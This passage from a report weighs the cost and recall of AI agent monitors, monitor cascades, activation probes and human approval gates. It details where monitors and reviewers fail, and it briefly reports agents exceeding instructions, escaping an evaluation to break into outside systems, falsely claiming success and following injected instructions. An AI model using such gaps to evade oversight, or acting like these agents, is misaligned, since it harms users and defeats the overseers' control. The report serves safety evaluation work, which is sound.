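| Dangerous commands seeded in a study | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% | Not stated, August 2026 |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before hardening | Not stated | 12% | – | Not stated |
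| Apollo Research's attacks, after hardening | Not stated | 7% | – | Not stated, August 2026 |

The 52 real actions come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed nine of them, a rate of 17%. The interval around that rate runs from 9% to 30%, which in the example deployment means about five to fifteen missed harmful calls a month, or $20,000 to $60,000 in losses. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side would take about 600 cases.

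The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to decide which parts of the transcript the classifier receives, so the classifier may do worse on new overeager actions. Even so, Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the five figures for a company worried about agents exceeding their instructions.

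The synthetic set covers only one kind of harm, sending data to outsiders, and many of the attempts are disguised. The gap between 5.7% and 17% is too large to be chance. One likely reason is that users hardly ever want an agent to send their passwords to a stranger, whereas whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

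In the seeded study, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these and missed 116. This resembles seeding in live work, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the study left out ambiguous commands. The interval is also too narrow if many sessions used the same command, because repeated cases add less information than new ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used.

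Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, placed synthetic attacks inside real coding sessions. Some sent data out, some threatened safety, and others were broader failures. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, but Apollo also tested the classifier on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. On that set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be nearly 8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a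 miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

The 17%, 11% and 7% figures come from different tests, so together they don't show progress. Anthropic also doesn't say which model the August classifier used or whether the seeded study took place before or after the hardening. Apollo's before-and-after comparison is better evidence of improvement because both versions faced the same attacks.

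Some security tests provide almost no information about a monitor's recall because attacks rarely succeed even without the monitor. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts on each model failed. But without auto mode or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the monitor could have prevented very few successful attacks. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, which suggests that the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

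### Comparing monitors on the same examples

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on the same 3,010 examples. Half of the examples contain misbehaviour, and each of these is paired with a harmless response to the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by learning which tasks look dangerous.

The largest group, with 1,172 examples, covers violations of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code. Another 962 involve sycophancy or bias, where a hint in the prompt leads a model to answer incorrectly a question it answers correctly without the hint. In the remaining 876, a response exploits a loophole in the task to appear successful. A response counted as exploiting a loophole only if two experts agreed.

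Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70% across the models. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but raised somewhat more false alarms, while the small Qwen3-0.6B missed a lot and raised fewer.

This pattern resembles a ROC curve, which follows one model across many thresholds, but it compares different models that each give a single yes-or-no verdict per example. The correlation of −0.54 is only moderate. Many models were worse than some competitor on both measures, while a few, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, achieved a good balance. A company using one of the worse models could therefore reduce both misses and false alarms by switching to a better one, which moving the threshold couldn't do.

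The wording of the monitor's instructions also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues required models to quote evidence of misbehaviour, the models missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because the evidence for it is spread across a whole response.

Training a monitor on known misbehaviour made it good at detecting similar cases but not other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to recognise safety violations in code. Its miss rate for these violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the trained model missed 86% of cases where code exploited loopholes. A company that tested the monitor only on safety violations would have thought it nearly perfect.

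The rankings are dated because the researchers mostly chose cheap models, and several now have successors. The examples cover question answering, coding and reasoning tasks, so they are a limited guide to agents that act on live systems. The 1,505 harmless examples are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%, which would produce only one or two flags. Half of the examples are harmful, so a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have 90% precision on the benchmark. In the example deployment, where harm is much rarer, only about one of the same monitor's flags in 2,200 would be correct.

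### What OpenAI reports about its own agents

Companies can also publish results from live monitoring, where nobody knows how many harmful actions there were. OpenAI did so in March 2026 for the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads sessions after they finish and sends suspicious ones to people. It covers more than 99.9% of traffic and has access to the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning.

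Access to an agent's reasoning can greatly increase a monitor's recall. Charnock and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which this access raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so recall measured on one of these systems doesn't predict recall on the other.

In five months, OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real session triggered an alert at the highest severity level. There may have been no serious misbehaviour, or the monitor may have missed it.

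OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, for example, the monitor could still miss up to 26% of misbehaviour, at 95% confidence. With a hundred reports, the limit would be 3%. Both limits assume that the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, which they almost certainly weren't.

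OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure its monitor's miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says this test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects.

### From a flag to a human decision

A flag from an after-the-fact monitor has no effect until somebody acts on it. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to judge the whole process. It objects that OpenAI's comparison with employee reports shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often later filters discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it.

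The losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its traffic, the monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see. The company then catches about 36% of harmful sessions, although it could truthfully advertise 99.9% coverage and a monitor with 80% recall. (All four figures are assumptions.)

GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

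1. Publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Publish the share of those reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Publish the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

Later disclosures supply some of this information and show why coverage should be broken down by type of deployment, since monitoring can cover a high share of total traffic and still leave out the riskiest work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations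 in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

METR found gaps at Anthropic too. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring. The monitoring did not cover agents run outside Claude Code, and it missed the calls of subagents, which are agents started by other agents. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, that after-the-fact monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents.

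Much less is known about human review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's own reports that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Most of the rest may be false alarms that the filters were right to discard, but Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the automated summaries or the human reviews. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without checking the effect on recall. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

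Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested automated monitors for both companies. They know of no comparable published test of the people who review the flags. They propose planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. For after-the-fact monitoring, that count gives the miss rate for the net-benefit formula. If reviewers see only what the monitor flags, the monitor's recall is only an upper limit on the share of harm the company can catch.

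## What do automated checks cost, and when can they be made cheaper?

An automated check on one action can cost well under a thousandth of a cent or more than five cents, depending mostly on how much text a model has to read and write. Cheap checks tend to fail on kinds of harm they weren't built for, so a common compromise is a cascade, which runs a cheap check on every action and an expensive one only on the actions the cheap one flags. A cascade can remove most of the cost, but only if the cheap check is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

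### Paying by the token

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Providers charge for each token a model reads and usually charge more for each one it writes. Pramod and colleagues use this to price a monitor. In simplified notation, the cost of monitoring one session is

p × (R₁ + R₂ + …) + q × n × (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Each R is the number of tokens the monitor reads at one check, and each W is the number it writes in one answer. The price is p per token read and q per token written. Some monitors answer the same question several times and average the scores, and n is the number of answers.

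Suppose a session has 100 messages of 500 tokens each, and reading costs $2 per million tokens. Suppose also that the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for cached text, which is text for which it has kept the model's earlier work. The table shows what the monitor's reading would cost.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 50,000 | $0.10 |
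| Whole history at every message | 2,525,000 | $5.05 |
| Whole history at every message, with caching | 2,525,000 | $0.60 |
| Last ten messages at every message | 477,500 | $0.96 |
| Whole history at every tenth message | 275,000 | $0.55 |

In a 100-message session, rereading the whole history costs about 50 times as much as reading each message once, because the monitor reads the first message 100 times, the second 99 times, and so on. The cost grows roughly with the square of the session's length, so a 200-message session would cost about $20. The last two options are cheaper, but a monitor that reads ten messages at a time can't connect requests that a user has spread over fifty, and one that checks every tenth message lets up to nine pass before it checks.

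The text an automated check writes can cost as much as the text it reads. At an assumed $10 per million tokens written, 100 verdicts of 50 tokens each cost $0.05. Pramod and colleagues estimate that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes answers 10 to 100 times longer, which would raise the cost to between $0.50 and $5. Averaging five answers per verdict would multiply that cost by five.

Rereading the session history improves detection. In tests on one model, with false alarms capped at 10% of harmless sessions, a monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the sessions in which a user had split up a harmful request, while a monitor given the whole history caught 94%. If that 16-point gain carried over to the example deployment, with its 10,000 sessions a month, it would stop 8 more of the 50 harmful calls. Without caching, the extra reading would cost $49,500 a month, or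 about $6,200 for each additional call stopped, which is more than the $4,000 loss prevented per call. With caching, it would cost $4,950, or about $620 per call, so whether the monitor is worth buying depends on how the provider bills repeated text.

### Waiting for the verdict

A blocking check also makes the agent wait while the monitor reads its input and writes its answer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed a small language model on an Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip, in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They are developing a competing chip, so they benefit if the B300 looks slow. With one user, the model wrote a token every 2.15 milliseconds. At that speed, a one-word verdict would add almost nothing to the reading time, but 500 tokens of reasoning would add about 1.1 seconds per call, or nearly two minutes over a session of 100 calls.

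When sixteen users shared the chip, each token used about a third of the energy but took three times as long to arrive. Sharing hardware therefore makes monitoring cheaper but slower, which suits a check made after the session. For a blocking check, the price per token may understate the cost of the capacity needed.

### From fixed rules to reasoning models

Fixed rules are the cheapest checks. They take less than a millisecond and work very well when a program can compute the right answer. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a program that used the tool results an agent had received to recalculate the total it reported. The program caught 60% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy ones. It caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. But few tasks have an answer that a program can recalculate, and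 63 healthy runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several small classifiers on 5,924 prompts, just over half of which were jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). The support vector machine (SVM) and LightGBM in the table rely mainly on how often words and phrases occur, and they run on ordinary processors. The other three are neural networks and run on graphics chips.

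| Classifier | Cost per million checks | Delay | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | $0.17 | 3.4 ms | 0.964 |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 49.4 ms | 0.968 |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 24.3 ms | 0.960 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 27.5 ms | 0.963 |
| Gemma-2B | $13.54 | 48.5 ms | 0.974 |

The most expensive of these classifiers costs 80 times as much as the cheapest and is barely more accurate. It still costs far less than the $2,000 per million assumed for the check in the example deployment. The prices are somewhat too low because they are calculated for a machine that is never idle, and because most of the prompts are much shorter than an agent's session. The test data also came from the same sources as the training data, which inflates the measured accuracy of all five classifiers.

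A small classifier can also beat a large model at a narrow task. Agents sometimes tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls "false success". Advani trained classifiers to detect it using completed runs from two benchmarks. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the classifiers learned which words and phrases accompany false success. On AppWorld, which covers tasks in personal apps, they learned from the sequence of calls the agent made. One classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per run, compared with about 4,000 milliseconds for a language model used as a judge.

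Advani compared the detector with the judges by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks absent from its training data, the detector scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. No judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench or 0.54 on AppWorld. The judges tended to accept an agent's claims when it sounded confident, even when they had the full task specification.

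Advani also reports that, when each flags 10% of runs, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is biased against the judge because the two were tested on different sets of runs. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only about 21% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it is the better evidence here, although the judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

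The detector's main weakness is that it needs separate training for each setting. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to just under 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought it back to about 0.8, so a company would need to budget for some labelling in every new area.

### A watchdog that never reads the task

Dubey's main monitor learns from healthy runs, so it doesn't need examples of failure. It learns to predict the next step's telemetry, which here means measurements such as which tool the agent called, how long the call took, whether it returned an error, and a crude numerical summary of the text. During a new run, it adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Measuring and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

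This works best on failures that change how the agent behaves. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the setting. It did much worse when the agent behaved normally but the content was wrong. It caught only 28% of cases of corrupted content, rising to 59% after Dubey added measurements aimed at them, and only one of three fabricated results. It also missed all seven runs in which the agent quietly gave up, though a simple rule that looked for an empty or unfinished last step caught them all.

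The threshold also doesn't transfer between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of one model and applied it to another model doing the same tasks, the monitor performed no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.885. Recalibrating takes seconds, but whenever the company changes its agent, someone has to collect new runs and confirm that they are healthy.

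### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas running a second model of similar capability over every interaction could double that cost. But only whoever runs the model can see its activations, so a company that rents its agent's model through a provider usually has to rely on the provider's probes.

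*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scores each monitor by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, and the uncertainty is wide enough to call the two comparable. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Flash-Lite, a smaller language model, did worse than the probe, with an error of 3.71%.

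The averages conceal large differences between types of prompt. A simple probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because it averaged its scores over the whole text and the harmful part barely changed the average. The selected probe, which takes the highest score over short stretches of text, missed 3% of these attacks. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. The study covers only the prompts that users send, so it doesn't establish how well probes would catch an agent's harmful actions.

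Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. The version that Anthropic described in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and Anthropic reported that a version announced in 2026 adds about 1%. The newer version is a cascade that runs a probe on every exchange and a larger classifier only on suspicious ones.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

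Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ per call and flags a share r₁ of harmful calls and f₁ of harmless ones. The costly check costs c₂, and of the calls that reach it, it flags a share r₂ of the harmful ones and f₂ of the harmless ones. With base rate π, the cascade has

cost per call = c₁ + [πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁]c₂

recall = r₁r₂

false-alarm rate = f₁f₂

When harm is rare, the cost is close to c₁ + f₁c₂. The average delay follows the same pattern. The cascade's recall cannot exceed r₁, however good the costly check is, because harmful calls that the cheap check passes never reach it.

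A company can't take r₂ and f₂ from the costly check's results on ordinary traffic, because in the cascade that check runs only on calls the cheap one has flagged. The harmless calls in that group look suspicious, so the costly check will probably flag a larger share of them than usual. The harmful calls may be easier to catch than usual, since the cheap check has already flagged them. The company has to test the whole cascade, or at least the costly check on what the cheap one flags.

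In the example deployment, the large classifier stops 45 of the 50 harmful calls for $28,010 a month, of which about $27,000 is for computation. Suppose a check costing $100 a month passes 10% of all calls to the large classifier, including 95% of the harmful ones. This cascade stops about 43 harmful calls for roughly $3,800. The small classifier stops 40 for $3,010, so each additional call the cascade stops costs about $300. Running the large classifier on every call would stop about two more than the cascade but cost $24,200 extra, or about $10,800 per additional call stopped. If each harmful call causes a loss of $4,000, the cascade is the best choice of the three.

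In some cascades, the cheap check passes calls that look clearly safe, blocks those that look clearly harmful, and sends on only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues built one from a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though again with wide uncertainty.

### How Claude Code's auto mode does it

Auto mode applies free rules before it calls its classifier. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and users can add their own rules. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Everything else goes to it, including starting subagents.

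Rules that allow too much would undo this, so when Claude Code enters auto mode, it drops any user rule it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the shell. Many users set up such rules for convenience when they approve actions by hand. If the rules stayed active, the classifier would never check the most dangerous commands, and r₁ in the formula would fall sharply without affecting the classifier's own test results.

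The classifier is itself a cascade. Its fast filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single yes-or-no token. If it flags the action, the same model runs again on the same text, with only the final instruction changed, and reasons before it decides. Nearly all of the input is therefore already cached.

For a history of 10,000 tokens, of which all but the latest 500 are cached, with 500 tokens of reasoning and the same assumed prices as before, the filter costs about $0.0029 per call and the reasoning stage about $0.007. If the filter sends 8.5% of calls to the reasoning stage, as in Anthropic's test on ordinary traffic, the average cost is about $0.0035 per call, compared with $0.0079 for reasoning about every call.

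Leaving out the agent's prose and the tool results also shortens the input, and Anthropic found that it improved detection. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed even less, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The reasoning stage discards about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags. As a result, false alarms fall from 8.5% to 0.4%, while misses on real overeager actions rise from 6.6% to 17%. The reasoning may cause some of the new misses, because it can lead the model to conclude wrongly that the user gave permission.

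Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm costs. If these rates held in the example deployment, the reasoning stage would avoid about 81,000 false alarms a month, or about eight per session, and let through about 5 more harmful calls. Those calls would cost $20,800, and avoiding the false alarms would save about $20,250 at $0.25 each, so the two nearly cancel. But false alarms would also sometimes make agents abandon useful work. If one in twenty led an agent to give up on a task worth $50, as assumed earlier, the reasoning stage would save about another $200,000.

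### When the cheap check sorts badly

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WebOverlay*, tested a cascade that put a cheap image detector in front of a more accurate model, and it failed. The task was finding web pages on which a cookie notice or pop-up covers the content, not monitoring agents. The detector's AUROC was only about 0.70. To keep 95% of the covered pages, it had to pass 89% of all pages to the accurate model, which saved almost nothing. When it passed on 47%, it missed 31% of the covered pages. Huang and colleagues recommend running the accurate model on every page.

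The same trade would lose money in the example deployment. Sending only 47% of calls to the large classifier would save about $14,400 a month, but missing 31% of the harmful calls it would have caught would cost about $56,000. At the more cautious setting, the company would save about $3,000 and lose $9,000 to missed calls. Only the loosest published threshold would miss none of the harmful calls that the large classifier would catch. It sends 99% of all calls to that classifier, so it would save only about $300 a month, and the cheap check would have to cost less than that to be worth adding.

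A cheap check that sorts prompts well in testing can also sort them badly in use. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade of fixed rules, LightGBM and Mamba-130M, in which Mamba-130M received only the prompts that LightGBM was unsure about. They tested it on 3,196 attacks from sources absent from the training data. The rules and LightGBM let 2,307 of them (72%) through because the attacks used unfamiliar vocabulary. LightGBM was confident about most of these, so Mamba-130M never received them and caught only 397 of the 2,307. The cascade saved $3.22 per million prompts but caught about 40% of the attacks, whereas Mamba-130M caught 97.5% when it judged every prompt.

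Mamba-130M's published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the cascade's failure shows the danger of a cheap check that has high confidence in wrong verdicts. If its confidence on new attacks were low, it would send them to the costly check, which could correct it. One inexpensive safeguard is to also send the costly check a small random sample of the calls that the cheap check approves. In the example deployment, sending 1% of these calls to the large classifier would cost about $240 a month. The sample would catch little harm directly, but repeated finds would show the company that the cheap check had stopped working.

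### One strong monitor or several cheap ones?

A smaller model can be a better monitor than a larger one. In the cascades that Kramár and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

Changing the question a monitor is asked can help more than changing the model. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that judged the intent of the messages in a session, and its AUROC on prompt injections was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When they asked the same model to judge the agent's latest action instead, AUROC rose to 0.985. Model size still mattered on these attacks. When judging the latest action, a 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for a 2-billion-parameter model. On split-up requests, even the smallest model stayed at 0.90 or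 above.

Several cheap monitors can combine into a strong one if they miss different failures. Dubey's telemetry monitor and a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly opposite strengths. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context, while the judge caught only 18% of those but every case in which the agent drifted from its goal. But a weak judge adds little to a good detector, even when the two make different mistakes. Advani found that combining the false-success detector with a judge raised AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

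In the example deployment, the small classifier misses 10 harmful calls a month. If another $3,010 check caught half of them, the two checks together would stop 45, as many as the large classifier, for about $6,000 instead of $28,010. The extra check would pay for itself if it stopped just one more call. But a copy of the same model with slightly different instructions might catch none of the 10.

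False alarms limit how many monitors a company can usefully add, because each monitor produces its own. If a person handles every flag at $5, another check with the same error rates would cost about $22,000 a month and would have to stop six more harmful calls, rather than one, to be worth running. In that case the company would do better to use the extra monitor in a cascade, where it removes false alarms instead of adding them, or to spend the money on a more accurate model.

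## How well do human approval gates work, and what do they cost?

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones when they are reviewing many requests, few of which are dangerous. In the largest published test, reviewers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In two smaller experiments, where harmful requests were common, reviewers stopped between 45% and 76% of them. Each approval also takes a person's time and delays the agent, so a gate tends to be worthwhile only for actions that are unusually likely to cause harm or could cause a great deal of it.

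### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested both auto mode's classifier and 1,053 human testers on seeded dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Each saw one dangerous command during a coding session, and approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% interval 12–16%) refused, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the testers caught a command that the classifier let through, and vice versa. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

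| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, because people stopped only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. This weakens the earlier economic case for reviewing calls that a check has passed. If each review costs $5 and the reviewer is always right, reviewing these calls pays once more than about one in 160 is harmful, but the threshold rises to about one in nine if the reviewer catches only 5% of what the check misses.

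People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

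These results also call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, but might also be busier. The study left out ambiguous commands, such as the branch deletion described earlier, where a user's private knowledge matters most. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study gives their recall but not their false-alarm rate.

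Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

### Approval rates and real sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on automated approval, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most requests are probably safe. In the example deployment, one call in 20,000 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.995% of calls.

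Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they do object when they have something substantial to consider. But many users probably reject plans only because they want a different approach, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

The share of users who switch the prompts off is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks, so a gate stops nothing in those sessions, even if the user would have reviewed each prompt carefully.

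Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little support to the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

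Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

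That comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but it did not assign sessions to modes at random. Some users may keep manual approval for their most delicate production work, which would raise the manual figure even if the gate worked well. The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes overall. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

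### When harmful requests are common

People did much better in two experiments from outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and completed 94% of the actions the tasks required.

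In another group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and escalated the other 10 to the participant. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them, so every miss was a human approval. A company that measures how often its classifier escalates harmful actions would record 100% recall here, even though nearly half of the overreaching actions went ahead.

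Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but participants may have been happy for the agent to phone the airport. Among those asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call, while only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. The 59.6% figure is therefore hard to compare with the share of testers who refused a clearly dangerous command.

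Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people make better approval decisions when they see more evidence. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

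Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 68% | 88% | 38.6 s |
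| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 76% | 86% | 33.2 s |

With more information, reviewers made better decisions but took longer and mistakenly refused more actions. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain, because the adjusted difference ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than with the plain log to 4 points more. Reviewers did equally well with the two screens on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

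In both experiments, harmful requests made up 39–50% of the total, and participants had no other task. Anthropic's testers were also writing code and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how developers work. Their much lower score is consistent with psychologists' finding that people miss targets more often when they are rare, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

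### Why attention fails

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from security warnings, and Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs more readily when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. An agent's prompts look alike by design. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns permission rules from past approvals could therefore keep allowing actions that users approved only because they were tired of being asked.

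People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained staff are susceptible too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to explain all of those misses.

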